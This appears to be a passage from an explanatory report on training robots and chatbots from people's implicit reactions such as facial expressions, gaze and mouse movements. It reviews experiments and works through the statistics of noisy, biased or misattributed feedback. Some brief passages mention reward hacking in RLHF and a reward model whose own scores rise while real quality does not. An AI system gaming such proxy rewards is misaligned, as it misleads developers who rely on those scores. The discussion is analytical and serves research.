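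### Good surprises and bad surprises

The pasta experiment gives a better idea of how people differ, because everyone saw the same obvious mistake. Stiber and colleagues noted that no two participants reacted in the same way. On average, reactions began half a second after the drop and lasted about 12 seconds, with a standard deviation of 7 seconds, so some people's faces returned to normal much sooner than others'. The experimenter stayed in another room to avoid encouraging people to react.

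The researchers also tested their detector on the four of the 23 participants they had left out of its training. It missed the drop with the two whose faces had shown no reaction, and gave two false alarms per trial with the two who had reacted to every pick-up. Making it more sensitive wouldn't have helped with the first two and could only have made it worse with the others.

Stiber and colleagues next tried the detector on five new people who taught the robot to sort pipes into bins. Each person saw three mistakes, such as the robot dropping a pipe, putting it in the wrong bin or failing to pick it up. They had trained the detector only on reactions to the dropped pasta, but it detected 11 of the 15 mistakes. This is good evidence that it could generalise to new people and new kinds of error, though the group was very small.

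Detection was slower than in the pasta experiment, with a typical delay of 6 seconds rather than 3.3. The delay was 2.2 seconds for physical accidents such as drops, but 8.5 for failed attempts to pick something up. By then, a robot may have moved on to another task and could attribute the reaction to the wrong action. People themselves were often quicker. When a mistake unfolded gradually, they tended to react before the researchers watching the video were certain that anything was wrong.

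The detector also couldn't distinguish pleasant surprises from unpleasant ones. All of its false alarms in the two experiments came from reactions to something else the robot had done, such as placing an object correctly. Some people looked relieved when the robot got something right after an earlier mistake, and the detector counted their relief as a reaction to another error. Two images in the paper show similar reactions, although the robot has just placed a pipe properly in one and is pushing the bin with the pipe in the other.

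A detector like this registers when a face departs from its usual state and attributes the change to a robot error. This works reasonably well when nearly all surprises are bad, as they were in these experiments because the researchers had planned the mistakes. It would work less well with a robot that was learning. As the robot improved, more of the surprises would be good, and the detector would increasingly penalize it for doing better than its owner expected. For a reward model, such a detector has a high visibility rate, v, but cannot distinguish positive reactions from negative ones.

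Stiber and colleagues also tried tailoring the detector to each of the five people by training it on one of the person's three rounds and testing it on the other two. This reduced the 6-second delay by 0.74 seconds, or about an eighth. They compare the improvement to the advantage that friends have over strangers in reading each other's faces. But part of it may have come from the task rather than the person, because the extra round also gave the detector its first examples of reactions to pipe sorting. The researchers could have checked this by tuning the detector on someone else's round of the same task to see whether that helped as much. The reported gain was also only in speed, so it doesn't show that tuning could help the detector distinguish a person's relief from her annoyance.

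### Faces made on purpose

None of these participants had to make deliberate facial expressions for the machine. A developer could avoid some of the ambiguity by asking people to smile when they approve and look sad when they don't. Such expressions are explicit feedback, much like pressing a button.

Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, tested the effect of asking people to use facial expressions when training a program. At the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, 561 visitors aged 6 to 72 trained a program to play a version of Super Mario Bros by pressing one key for good behaviour and another for bad. The researchers told some of them that the program would also learn from their expressions, although only the keys had any effect. Some participants, including some of those told to use their faces, also saw a leaderboard comparing their program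 with those of family or friends training in the same room. After exclusions, 498 people remained.

The researchers then trained a neural network to predict, from the two seconds of video around each press, which key the person had used. They always tested it on people who weren't in its training data. The table shows how often it was right, compared with about 50% for guessing.

| What participants were told or shown | "Good" presses | "Bad" presses | All presses |
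|---|---|---|---|
| Use the keys | 62% | 69% | 66% |
| Use the keys and your face | 65% | 73% | 70% |
| Use the keys, with a leaderboard | 75% | 70% | 73% |
| Use the keys and your face, with a leaderboard | 79% | 75% | 78% |

Telling people to use their faces improved accuracy by 4 or 5 percentage points. The leaderboard improved it by 7 or 8, even though it included no instruction to be expressive. People moved their faces more in both cases, mostly around the mouth with the instruction alone and across almost the whole face with competition. So giving people a reason to care about the result made their faces easier to read than telling them to be expressive did. But they were competing with relatives a few feet away, and someone training a robot alone at home wouldn't have that strong social pressure.

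Even the 66% from the first group probably overstates how well software can read spontaneous approval. The network analysed only moments when someone had already decided that the program's behaviour deserved a response. This excluded opinions too mild to prompt a key press, and periods when people had no opinion but still made unrelated movements, such as scratching their noses. A robot without a keyboard would have no key press to identify which two seconds to examine. The visitors also knew that they were teaching, unlike the taxi's observers.

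In a simulation, Li and colleagues replaced the actual key presses with the network's guesses and trained the game-playing program again. With guesses for any of the first three groups, the program did only slightly better than with random feedback. The guesses for the fourth group were 78% accurate, and with them the program made real progress, though it scored only about half as well as when the sign of every press was right. The simulation replayed games in which the program had learned from real presses, so it can't show how people would have responded to a program that misread their faces.

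### Reactions that fade

The museum visitors pressed the keys more and more often at first, then far less. Earlier experiments had found the same decline, and it is one of the main reasons for wanting to learn from faces instead. *REACT* (2024) is a pair of datasets containing people's nonverbal reactions to a robot and their explicit evaluations of it, collected while they worked with it on a task. The analyses suggest that people's nonverbal signals may also become more muted as an interaction goes on.

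If so, the experiments above overestimate how often people would react to a robot they used every day, because the machine was still new to many of the participants. The Space Invaders study took about 18 minutes, the pasta experiment took about half an hour, and the museum visitors trained for at most 15 minutes.

Fading reactions could also be mistaken for improvement in the system. Suppose a robot makes 20 mistakes in its first week and its owner frowns at ten of them. Three months later it still makes 20 mistakes a week, but she has got used to them and frowns at only four. If the system measured annoyance by counting frowns, it would record a 60% drop. With explicit ratings from both periods, researchers could tell whether her opinion had changed or she was only frowning less. Few datasets allow this comparison. The two closest public ones that *REACT* identifies recorded people watching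 robots or agents perform badly, whereas participants in *REACT* also took part in the task and rated the robot.

The two datasets form one chapter of Candon (2026), *Robot Learning During Collaborations with Non-Expert Robot Users*, a Yale dissertation that treats the face as one of several sources of feedback, along with the person's own work. In a related experiment, Candon, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration*, had people assemble pizzas with a robot and rate its actions by pressing buttons. The robot also inferred their preferences from the actions they took themselves. In simulations, using both kinds of feedback gave better estimates of a person's preferences, and the trial with real people showed a similar trend. A person's actions can reveal her preferences however expressive her face is, but only when she shares the task,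 so they can't replace facial reactions for someone who is just watching.

### Reading behaviour in front of a chatbot

Only 1–3% of chatbot users rate answers with buttons such as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, according to earlier research cited in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026). Explicit ratings therefore come from a small and possibly unusual minority, which gives developers a reason to look for feedback that people give without trying. The 1–3% figure counts users, so it isn't directly comparable with v, which counts events.

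Chang and colleagues tested whether mouse movements and gaze could show which chatbot answers people preferred. They recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and had them ask chatbots about topics they had chosen. In 695 cases, a worker saw two chatbots' answers side by side and said which was better. The researchers recorded the position of the mouse and used the worker's webcam to estimate which part of the text the worker was looking at. Although the webcam was pointed at the worker's face, the researchers didn't record video or measure expressions, so the study didn't test facial cues.

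Models that used only the text of the question and the answers predicted the worker's choice about 55% of the time. All of the chatbots gave decent answers, so the text often did little to separate them. A classifier that also used gaze and mouse data from the worker's reading of the answers was right 64% of the time. People tended to read further into an answer they liked and to spend longer on it. Accuracy fell only to 62.7% without the gaze data, and to 60.9% without the mouse data. The mouse data was especially useful for long answers, which people had to scroll through.

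The 64% accuracy may be slightly inflated, because the researchers picked the 50 most useful measurements using all the data, including the cases on which they then tested the classifier. When they used every measurement, accuracy was 60.7%. Removing useless measurements can legitimately improve a classifier, so the true figure probably lies between the two. Also, 27 workers completed 80% of the tasks. If the same workers were in both the training and the test data, the classifier may have scored higher because it had been trained on their habits.

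A gain of 6 to 9 points is still useful when predictions from the text alone are barely better than chance. When the researchers used predicted preferences to train eight small language models, predictions based on text and mouse movements improved the models' answers almost three times as much as those based on text alone, as scored by another AI model. But the setting was favourable, because the workers knew they would have to choose between the answers and so had a reason to read both. An ordinary user sees one answer, and may stop reading because she has found what she needed.

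The workers' reading habits also varied widely. Some read steadily to the end, others went back over what they had already seen, and a few hardly read the answers at all. A long look could therefore be a sign of interest for one worker and routine for another. The researchers tried adding the identities of the five most active workers to the classifier's input, but this didn't help. This is a crude form of calibration, since the classifier still has to learn from a limited number of examples how each person differs.

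Chang and colleagues expect future assistants to use facial expressions and hand gestures as well. Facial expressions might clarify some cases that reading time can't, such as whether a user is rereading a paragraph because she finds it useful or because it makes no sense. But a frown alone wouldn't be enough, since a difficult answer can cause both concentration and displeasure.

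## The mathematics of learning from unreliable reactions

A robot can learn from its owner's face even if it sometimes misreads her. If it reads more than half of her reactions correctly and its mistakes are unrelated to each other, the correct readings will eventually outnumber the wrong ones by enough to show whether she approves. The visibility rate, v, and the sign accuracy, c, determine how long this takes. But if the robot keeps making the same mistake, seeing more reactions will make it more confident in the wrong answer.

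### How much one event can teach

One bit of information is enough to answer a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose the question is whether the owner liked what the robot just did. If she likes half of what it does, and her face is blank equally often after things she likes and things she dislikes, the average event provides

v × (1 − H(c)) bits.

Here H(c) = −c log₂ c − (1 − c) log₂(1 − c) is the binary entropy of c. It measures the uncertainty left after the robot reads a reaction, from 0 when every reading is correct to 1 when the readings are no better than chance.

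With illustrative values of v = 0.2 and c = 0.65, a visible reaction provides 0.066 bits. Four events in five produce no visible reaction, so the average event provides only 0.013 bits. Nobody has measured v or c for a household robot, but 0.65 is close to how often the judges in the taxi study and the program in the museum experiment were right.

An explicit label that is right 75% of the time provides 0.19 bits, as much as about 14 of these events. The 75% is also a rough estimate, based on how often people agree about chatbots' answers. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) used pairs of answers from a dataset that the AI company Anthropic built in 2022, when researchers and annotators agreed on 63% of pairs. If two people are each right with probability a, and their errors are independent, they agree on a² + (1 − a)² of the pairs. Agreement of 63% implies that each is right about 75% of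 the time.

Wu's 50 participants agreed with the existing labels on only 56% of pairs. By the same calculation, each label would be right about 67% of the time and worth about seven events. But the calculation assumes that one answer in every pair is objectively better. If people have different tastes, a person's labels could be a much better guide to her own opinions than these figures suggest.

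When c is near 0.5, the information in a reaction grows with the square of c − 0.5. Doubling v from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles the information per event, but raising c from 0.65 to 0.80 more than quadruples it. A robot would therefore gain more information if it read its owner's reactions twice as far above chance than if its owner reacted twice as often.

Even weak reactions can add up, because they take the owner no effort. A robot that did 100 things a day would get about as much information from its owner's face as from seven explicit labels. If she pressed a button after only one event in 50, her face would provide more than three times as much information as the button.

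These figures are too optimistic for a robot that rarely makes mistakes. If the owner dislikes only 5% of what it does, the robot can already guess her opinion most of the time, so a reaction read with the same accuracy provides only about a fifth as much information.

### From reactions to confidence

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, worked out how sure a program should be after several pieces of unreliable feedback. Many earlier systems converted "right" into a reward of, say, +1 and "wrong" into −1. Griffith and colleagues instead treated each as evidence about whether the action was correct. If d is the number of approving reactions minus the number of disapproving ones, the probability that the person approves is

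c^d / (c^d + (1 − c)^d).

This follows from Bayes' rule if approval and disapproval start out equally likely. Each approving reaction multiplies the odds of approval by c / (1 − c), and each disapproving reaction divides them by the same amount. Only the difference between the number of approving and disapproving reactions matters, so five smiles and no frowns are as convincing as 20 smiles and 15 frowns.

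At c = 0.65, a surplus of five makes approval 96% likely. If the owner approves, each visible reaction raises the surplus by 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30 on average, so reaching five takes about 17 visible reactions, or about 83 events at v = 0.2. The table shows how quickly the wait shortens as c rises.

| Sign accuracy, c | Bits per event | Events worth one explicit label | Surplus needed for 95% confidence | Average number of events to reach it |
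|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.001 | 131 | 15 | 750 |
| 0.65 | 0.013 | 14 | 5 | 83 |
| 0.80 | 0.056 | 3.4 | 3 | 25 |
| 0.90 | 0.106 | 1.8 | 2 | 12.5 |

All the rows assume v = 0.2 and an explicit label that is right 75% of the time.

The 83 events have to be repetitions of the same behaviour in similar circumstances. A robot could collect that many reactions to how it sets the table, but not to how it organises a birthday party. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz use a neural network to apply feedback from one situation to similar ones, so the program doesn't have to count reactions separately for each. In simulations, this method matched or beat the alternatives on average.

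Griffith and colleagues' method can also compare several actions. Suppose a robot has tried three shelves for the cups, and the owner's reactions give them surpluses (d) of 3, 1 and 0. If exactly one shelf is right, each shelf's probability is proportional to (c / (1 − c))^d, or 69%, 20% and 11% at c = 0.65. The robot then multiplies these by the probabilities it has learned from its own experience. If those were 20%, 60% and 20%, the combined probabilities would be 49%, 43% and 8%, so the owner's reactions would narrowly change the robot's first choice from the second shelf to the first.

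A larger surplus makes the robot more certain that an action is right, but doesn't show how much the owner likes it. The method therefore doesn't treat frequent smiles as a sign of enthusiasm, but it also can't distinguish a minor annoyance from a disaster.

Griffith and colleagues tested the method with a simulated teacher in small versions of the video games Pac-Man and Frogger. They varied how often the teacher gave feedback (v) and how often the feedback was right (c). The table shows how much the feedback improved on learning from the game's points alone, where 0 means no improvement. The bits are calculated assuming that right and wrong actions are equally common.

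| Simulated feedback | Bits per action | Gain in Pac-Man | Gain in Frogger |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every action, always right | 1 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| After half of actions, right 80% of the time | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| After a tenth of actions, always right | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| After every action, right 55% of the time | 0.007 | −0.01 | 0.02 |

The gains mostly depended on how much information the feedback carried. Feedback that was right 55% of the time made almost no difference, even though it came after every action. Feedback that was always right but came after only a tenth of actions helped much more, and in Pac-Man it did slightly better than more frequent feedback that was right 80% of the time. A robot could therefore learn more from an owner who seldom reacts but is easy to read than from one who reacts constantly but is hard to read.

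### Misjudging how reliable people are

The robot needs a value for c to use the formula. If it assumes 0.80 when the true value is 0.65, a surplus of two will make it 94% sure of something it should be only 78% sure of. If it assumes a value close to 0.5, it will hardly learn from reactions at all.

Griffith and colleagues tested the effects of underestimating and overestimating c with feedback that was right 80% of the time. When the program assumed 55%, it learned little faster than it would have without feedback. When it assumed 100%, it learned faster than when it assumed the correct 80%. That result is specific to these games and this quality of feedback, and they warn that overestimating c can leave a program with a worse strategy, especially when feedback is very infrequent.

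Researchers who combine several kinds of feedback face the same problem. They often use a "Boltzmann-rational" model, in which people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes, more often when the options are close. The probability of choosing A over B is

1 / (1 + e^(−β(u_A − u_B))),

where u is how much the person values each option and β is her reliability. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she nearly always chooses the better option. Ghosal and colleagues (2023), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, point out that researchers often give every kind of feedback the same β, chosen by rule of thumb. They found benefits from taking people's actual reliability into account, both in simulations with known biases and in a study of real users.

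Using a shared β for smiles and button presses could make a robot give smiles too much weight. Suppose an owner smiles three times at a behaviour and then presses a button for "bad". If smiles are right 65% of the time and button presses 75%, the odds of approval are (0.65/0.35)³ ÷ (0.75/0.25) ≈ 2.1, or a probability of 68%. A robot that treated smiles as equally reliable as button presses would estimate 90%. Because smiles are so much more frequent than button presses, even a modest overestimate of their reliability could let them outweigh the owner's deliberate feedback.

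### Mistakes that don't average out

The policy-shaping formula assumes that each misreading is independent of the others. This is reasonable if the camera occasionally mistakes a shadow for a frown. Such errors push the estimate in either direction, and their average effect shrinks as reactions accumulate. If a measurement has a random error with variance σ² and a constant bias b, the expected squared error of an average of n measurements is

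b² + σ²/n.

More data removes the random part but leaves b² untouched.

Smiling at amusing failures produces this kind of bias. In an invented example, a robot does 1,000 things. Its owner likes 500 of them, is annoyed by 400 ordinary mistakes, and is both annoyed and amused by 100 comical drops. She reacts visibly to a fifth of each group. The robot reads 75% of her reactions to the first two groups correctly. After the comical drops, she smiles 15 times and frowns five times.

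| Event | Visible reactions | Read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Things she likes | 100 | 75 |
| Ordinary mistakes | 80 | 60 |
| Comical drops | 20 | 5 |
| All events | 200 | 140 |

Overall, c is 0.70, which would be a good result for facial feedback. But for the comical drops, the robot has recorded a surplus of ten smiles. The policy-shaping formula therefore assigns a 99.98% probability that the owner likes them, and another 1,000 events would only raise it. A developer who looked only at the overall accuracy would have no reason to suspect a problem.

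Reactions can also share an error temporarily. If the owner is in a good mood all evening, she may smile at everything. When the errors in n readings have an average correlation of r, they cancel out only as well as those in n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent readings. At r = 0.3, the 17 reactions that should have been enough to determine the owner's opinion provide only about as much information as three independent ones. Waiting for reactions on several days would reduce the errors caused by moods, but not those caused by comical drops.

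### Correcting for known error rates

A reward model learns by minimising a loss, which is a penalty for predictions that don't match the labels. If many of the labels are wrong, it learns to predict the mistakes as well. *Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, 2013) showed how to change the loss so that, on average, it equals the original loss computed with correct labels.

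Their method uses two error rates. Let ρ₊ be the share of approving reactions that the decoder reads as disapproval, and ρ₋ the share of disapproving reactions that it reads as approval. For an event labelled as approval, the corrected loss is

((1 − ρ₋) × loss for approval − ρ₊ × loss for disapproval) / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋).

For an event labelled as disapproval, the two error rates swap places in the numerator, and so do the two losses.

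Suppose ρ₊ is 0.2 and ρ₋ is 0.4, because people often smile at failures. A label of approval then counts as 1.5 approvals minus half a disapproval, and a label of disapproval counts as two disapprovals minus one approval. Among ten events the owner actually liked, the decoder will label about eight as approval and two as disapproval. Together these labels count as 8 × 1.5 − 2 × 1 = 10 approvals and −8 × 0.5 + 2 × 2 = 0 disapprovals, which is correct. The correction removes the average effect of the wrong labels, but it can't identify which two were wrong.

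With this correction, Natarajan and colleagues' limit on the remaining error grows with 1 / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋), which is 2.5 here. That part of the error typically shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so keeping it as small as with clean labels could take about six times as many. When ρ₊ and ρ₋ add up to 1, the labels contain no information and the correction would divide by zero.

In their experiments, the method classified 98.5% of examples correctly on artificial data that a straight line could separate, after the researchers had flipped 40% of the training labels. On a small heart disease dataset, its accuracy was 83% with 20% of labels flipped but only 57% with 40% flipped.

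The error rates can't be worked out from the labels alone. If a robot reads 60% of its owner's reactions as approval, she may have approved 60% of the time, with the robot making no mistakes. But she would have approved only 50% of the time with the error rates above, and 67% of the time if both rates were 0.2. Natarajan and colleagues assumed in their proofs that the rates were known. In their experiments, they chose the rates that gave the best predictions on held-out noisy data, and found the method fairly robust to moderate errors in the rates. A robot could estimate the rates more directly by comparing some of its readings with explicit ratings.

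Even correct error rates wouldn't fix the comical drops, because the method assumes that errors depend only on whether the person approves. In the example, the robot misreads 25 of the 100 approving reactions and 35 of the 100 disapproving ones, so ρ₊ is 0.25 and ρ₋ is 0.35. It reads 75% of the reactions to comical drops as approval. The corrected estimate of how often she likes them is

(0.75 − 0.35) / (1 − 0.25 − 0.35) = 1.

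The correction raises the robot's estimate of the share of comical drops she likes from three-quarters to 100%.

Natarajan and colleagues did not address errors that are more likely for some examples than others, which they left to future work. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, trained language models on preferences that they had flipped more often for some examples than others. Their method estimated how the chance of a flip depended on features such as the length of an answer, and it outperformed the alternatives at every flip rate they tried. A robot could do something similar if it had a measure of how funny an event was and knew what the owner thought of some events.

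### Blaming the wrong event

A robot can read a frown correctly and still learn the wrong thing if it attributes the frown to the wrong action. Let a be the share of reactions that it matches to the right event. If it matches the rest to unrelated events, half of which the owner liked, those labels will be right half the time. The effective sign accuracy is then

a × c + (1 − a) × 0.5.

With c = 0.80 and a = 0.5, this is 0.65. Mismatching half of the reactions reduces the information in each by about three-quarters, because information depends on the square of the distance from 0.5, which falls from 0.30 to 0.15.

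Matching a reaction to the wrong event does more harm when one event regularly follows another. A robot that sweeps up the pieces right after dropping a cup, and attributes each frown to what it is doing a second later, will learn that its owner dislikes sweeping. This error is systematic, so repeated accidents will reinforce it.

Griffith and colleagues assumed that each piece of feedback referred to the action just performed and left delays to later research. One approach they suggest building on describes how long people take to respond using gamma distributions, bell-like curves with a longer tail on one side. The robot can then divide a reaction among several recent events in proportion to how well each delay fits the curve. This is more cautious than assigning the reaction to one event, but the robot learns less about any single event. It also can't account for a wince that comes before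 the event unless the robot allows for anticipation.

### When a blank face is informative

So far, we have assumed that the robot learns nothing from a blank face. This is correct only if the owner is equally likely to keep a blank face after events she likes and events she dislikes.

Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, studied the equivalent problem with deliberate feedback. Volunteers pressed buttons to reward or punish a virtual dog as it learned to chase rats that approached from 12 directions. In 125 of 227 training sessions, the volunteers usually rewarded correct moves but gave no feedback after most wrong ones. In 93 sessions they usually responded to both, in six they mostly punished mistakes, and in three they rarely responded.

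The researchers model silence with three numbers. A trainer misjudges an action with probability ε, stays silent after an action she considers correct with probability μ₊, and stays silent after one she considers wrong with probability μ₋. The probability of silence is

(1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋ after a correct action, and

εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋ after a wrong one.

For a trainer who mainly gives rewards, μ₊ might be 0.1 and μ₋ 0.9. If she misjudges 5% of actions, silence follows 14% of correct actions and 86% of wrong ones, so it is strong evidence of a mistake. For a trainer who mainly punishes, silence means the action was probably right. If μ₊ and μ₋ are equal, silence carries no information.

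Loftin and colleagues first tested a program that ignored silence and treated button presses as evidence rather than as amounts of reward. It learned the whole task in 53% of sessions, compared with 17% and 19% for two programs that added up rewards. In a second experiment, a program that also inferred the meaning of silence learned the task in significantly fewer steps than the one that ignored it. However, only 26 people finished training at least one dog in that experiment, and most sessions were reward-focused, which made silence more useful to the program.

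These habits can depend on who is training. Loftin and colleagues recruited some of their volunteers from dog-training groups, where people often learn to reward good behaviour and ignore bad behaviour. Among paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk who trained the same virtual dog, 85% of sessions had both frequent rewards and frequent punishments. Some people changed their approach partway through, for example by starting to punish mistakes once the dog was mostly right.

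A blank face is likely to be less informative, because people don't choose it as a teaching method. If an owner reacts visibly to 30% of what she likes and 10% of what she dislikes, a blank face raises the chance that she disliked the event only from 50% to 56%. But blank faces follow 80% of events, so they provide about 0.009 bits per event when averaged over all events, two-thirds as much as all the visible reactions in the first example.

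Treating a missing reaction as disapproval is risky. If the owner reacts more to things she dislikes, her blank face is evidence of approval instead. She may also have left the room, missed the event or got used to the robot. As the novelty wore off and she reacted less, the robot would wrongly infer that she was increasingly dissatisfied.

Once a trainer's button presses had shown which action was right in some situations, Loftin and colleagues' program could use those situations to learn whether she tended to stay silent after right actions or wrong ones. The volunteers' presses had an estimated error rate of only 8.5%, though the task was simple and the right answer was obvious. At that rate, one press provides as much information as about 44 events with v = 0.2 and c = 0.65.

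### Pooling people with opposite reactions

A single decoder for everyone can fail even if each person's reactions are easy to read. Suppose 70% of people mostly smile at what they like, and the other 30% mostly smile at what they dislike. A decoder that knew which group someone belonged to would read her correctly 80% of the time. One that treats every smile as approval has a pooled accuracy of

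0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62.

If reactions had the opposite meaning in half of people, the decoder's pooled accuracy would be 0.5, and faces would seem to contain no information. Even at an accuracy of 0.62, about 85% of the information in each reaction is lost.

The loss is shared unequally. The decoder is right 80% of the time about the majority and 20% about the minority. If it applies the pooled value of 0.62 to someone in the minority, after ten visible reactions it will typically assign about 95% probability to the opposite of what that person thinks. The 30% minority share is invented, and nobody knows how common such people are. But a low pooled accuracy could come from a population like this or from one whose faces are all hard to read.

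In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene introduced what is now a standard statistical method for combining judgments from people who differ in reliability. They developed it for doctors who disagree about the same patients. Their model assumes that each patient has a true condition that nobody observes, and that each doctor has their own error rates. The method starts with initial estimates of the true conditions, for example from a majority vote, and estimates each doctor's error rates by comparing their assessments with those estimates. It then re-estimates the conditions, giving more weight to doctors who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

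The same method could treat people watching a robot as the judges and their smiles and frowns as the diagnoses. For example, Ann and Beth might smile at what they like while Cara smiles at what she dislikes, with each following her usual pattern 80% of the time. If all three have the same opinions, Ann and Beth will react the same way to 68% of events, while Cara will match each of them on 32%. The method can use these figures to identify Cara as the odd one out and calculate how consistent each person is.

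But the robot can't tell who smiles at what she likes. If Cara were the one who smiled at good events, and Ann and Beth smiled at bad ones, the three would agree exactly as often as before. Every set of reactions has two equally good explanations, one with all the signs and opinions of the other reversed. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability, because no amount of the same kind of data can resolve it. The problem is even simpler with one person. If her chance of smiling depends on s × u, where s is her sign (+1 or −1) and u is how much she likes an event, then reversing both s and u changes nothing the robot can see.

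To choose between the explanations, the robot needs an anchor, which is information about a person's evaluation that doesn't come from her face, such as a payoff, a rating or a button press. Developers can also assume that most people smile at what they like, but this assumption fails for comical drops, when most of the smiles may come from annoyed people.

The Dawid–Skene model also assumes that each event has one correct label, which makes sense for a diagnosis but less so for taste. If Cara smiled at what she liked but liked what Ann and Beth disliked, her reactions would look the same as those of someone who shared their tastes but had reversed smiles. A robot that made this mistake would serve her what she dislikes. An anchor from Ann or Beth wouldn't help, because the robot needs to know what Cara herself thinks.

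The method is harder to use when people rarely react. If three people each react to 20% of events, independently, any two will both react to only 40 events in 1,000, and all three will react to only eight. A robot with one owner has no other person's reactions to compare with hers.

### How much noise reward models tolerate

A reward model can still learn when many of its training labels are wrong. In recent experiments, Wu trained reward models of two sizes on 160,800 pairs of chatbot answers, after randomly swapping the preferred and rejected answers in up to half of the pairs. Swapping 10% of the pairs lowered the smaller model's accuracy on new pairs by only 0.9 percentage points. Its accuracy was still above 61% with 30% swapped, and did not fall to chance until 50% were swapped.

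Random swaps have this limited effect because they weaken a preference without reversing it. If people prefer one kind of answer 80% of the time, swapping 30% of the labels reduces that to 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%. With enough data, a model can still learn which kind is better. If only 75% of the original labels were right, as the agreement figure suggests, 60% were right after the swaps. A large set of reactions with c = 0.65 could therefore be enough to train a useful reward model, as long as the errors were random.

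Accuracy doesn't capture all of the damage, however. Wu also measured the average difference between the scores a reward model gave to preferred and rejected answers. Swapping 16% of the labels halved this difference for the smaller model, and swapping 33% halved it for the larger one. Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 questions, and scored the chosen answers with a reward model trained without swaps. The benefit of choosing shrank as the share of swapped labels grew, and disappeared at 50%, where the labels are pure noise. Yet even the model trained on those labels gave its chosen answers higher scores as the number of candidates rose, so a developer who watched only those scores would think the system was improving.

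It also matters which labels are wrong. The table shows how often the smaller model disagreed with one trained on the original labels.

| Labels swapped | Disagreement with the original model |
|---|---|
| A random 10% | 11% |
| A random 30% | 20% |
| The 30% with the clearest preferences | 23% |
| The 30% with the closest preferences | 40% |
| A random 50% | 44% |

Swapping the labels on the closest 30% of pairs did almost as much damage as making the labels completely random. This is a concern for facial feedback, because people's faces reveal little about mild preferences, so a decoder will probably make many of its errors on close calls. But Wu reversed all of those pairs, whereas a decoder that guessed on them would get half right, which should do less harm.

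Most tests of noise tolerance don't address such patterns. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) follows what it calls a standard protocol of swapping the labels on pairs picked uniformly at random. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) similarly notes that most defences for models that learn from a fixed set of preferences address random noise, not deliberately chosen flips. A reward model that passes the standard test could still learn that people enjoy comical failures.

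Systematic errors can also go unnoticed in explicit labels. Wu describes a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. Correcting the bug changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples, but people found it only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release. In Wu's experiments, statistical tests could detect swapped labels even when only 10% of the labels were swapped, but the tests required several trained models or a reference known to be clean. A set of explicit ratings could serve as that reference for a system that learns from faces.

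Those ratings would need checking too. After Wu's participants had chosen between two answers, the website sometimes showed them the one they had rejected, described it as their choice and asked them to justify it. They noticed the swap in only 9% of 200 cases. This suggests that many of the preferences were weak, though it doesn't mean that the original choices were wrong, since participants made them before the swap. A robot that asked its owner about a close call might get an answer that she would not give again.

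## Trials of calibration to the individual

Researchers have tried several ways of fitting a decoder to an individual. Some methods need only a recording of the person's face, and others need the person to rate a number of events. A third group uses different actions and measures how the person's reactions change, to estimate what those reactions mean.

### Subtracting the resting face

Faces differ even at rest, and *DeepFN* (2021) describes the appearance and dynamics of action units as very person-specific. Suppose a program scores brow lowering from 0 to 5. One woman scores 1.2 when relaxed and 2.0 when displeased, while another scores 0 and 0.8. If the program reports displeasure at any score above 1, it will report displeasure in the first woman even when she is relaxed and miss it in the second. Subtracting each woman's resting score leaves a rise of 0.8 for both.

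The program first has to find a person's resting face, but *Self-Paced Neutral Expression-Disentangled Learning for Facial Expression Recognition* (2023) acknowledges that a matching neutral picture may not exist in real life. *Action Units Recognition Using Improved Pairwise Deep Architecture* (2021) describes two substitutes found by Baltrušaitis and colleagues, who developed OpenFace. One subtracts the person's median for each facial measurement, assuming that the face is neutral in many of the images. The other estimates the intensity of each action unit and then subtracts a low percentile of that person's estimates.

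If someone smiles through most of a birthday party, her median expression is a smile, so her relaxed face will look glum by comparison. A low percentile works better as the baseline because it needs only a few relaxed moments. Both methods subtract a fixed amount, so they can't correct for more complicated effects of a person's appearance.

*Relative Facial Action Unit Detection* (Khademi and Morency, 2014) describes a program that doesn't need a resting face for comparison. It compares each frame with the frames around it to decide whether an expression has recently grown, faded or stayed the same. On three public datasets, it detected action units significantly better than programs that judged each frame by itself. These tests measured how well the program detected facial movements, so they don't show that it could tell what anyone thought.

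Subtracting a person's resting face corrects for their usual level of expression. Dividing by how much their face usually moves also corrects for expressivity, as Cowen and colleagues did for whole countries. Neither correction helps when an expression means the opposite of what it usually does. Someone who smiles when things go wrong can have an ordinary resting face, and subtracting it still leaves the smile. Detecting this pattern requires a separate indication of what the person thinks, such as their own ratings.

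### Borrowing from other people

Training a separate decoder for each user would take many ratings, so the usual approach is to train one on many people and adjust it with a few of the new user's labelled reactions. A hierarchical model does this by treating the group average as if it were a certain number of extra examples.

Suppose 80% of smiles in the group mean approval, and the model counts this average as ten examples. If three of a new user's first five smiles mean approval, the estimate for her is (8 + 3) / (10 + 5), or 73%. If only 20 of her first 50 do, it falls to (8 + 20) / (10 + 50), or 47%. The group average strongly affects the estimate at first but has very little effect once she has given many examples. The more alike people in the group are, the more examples the average should count for.

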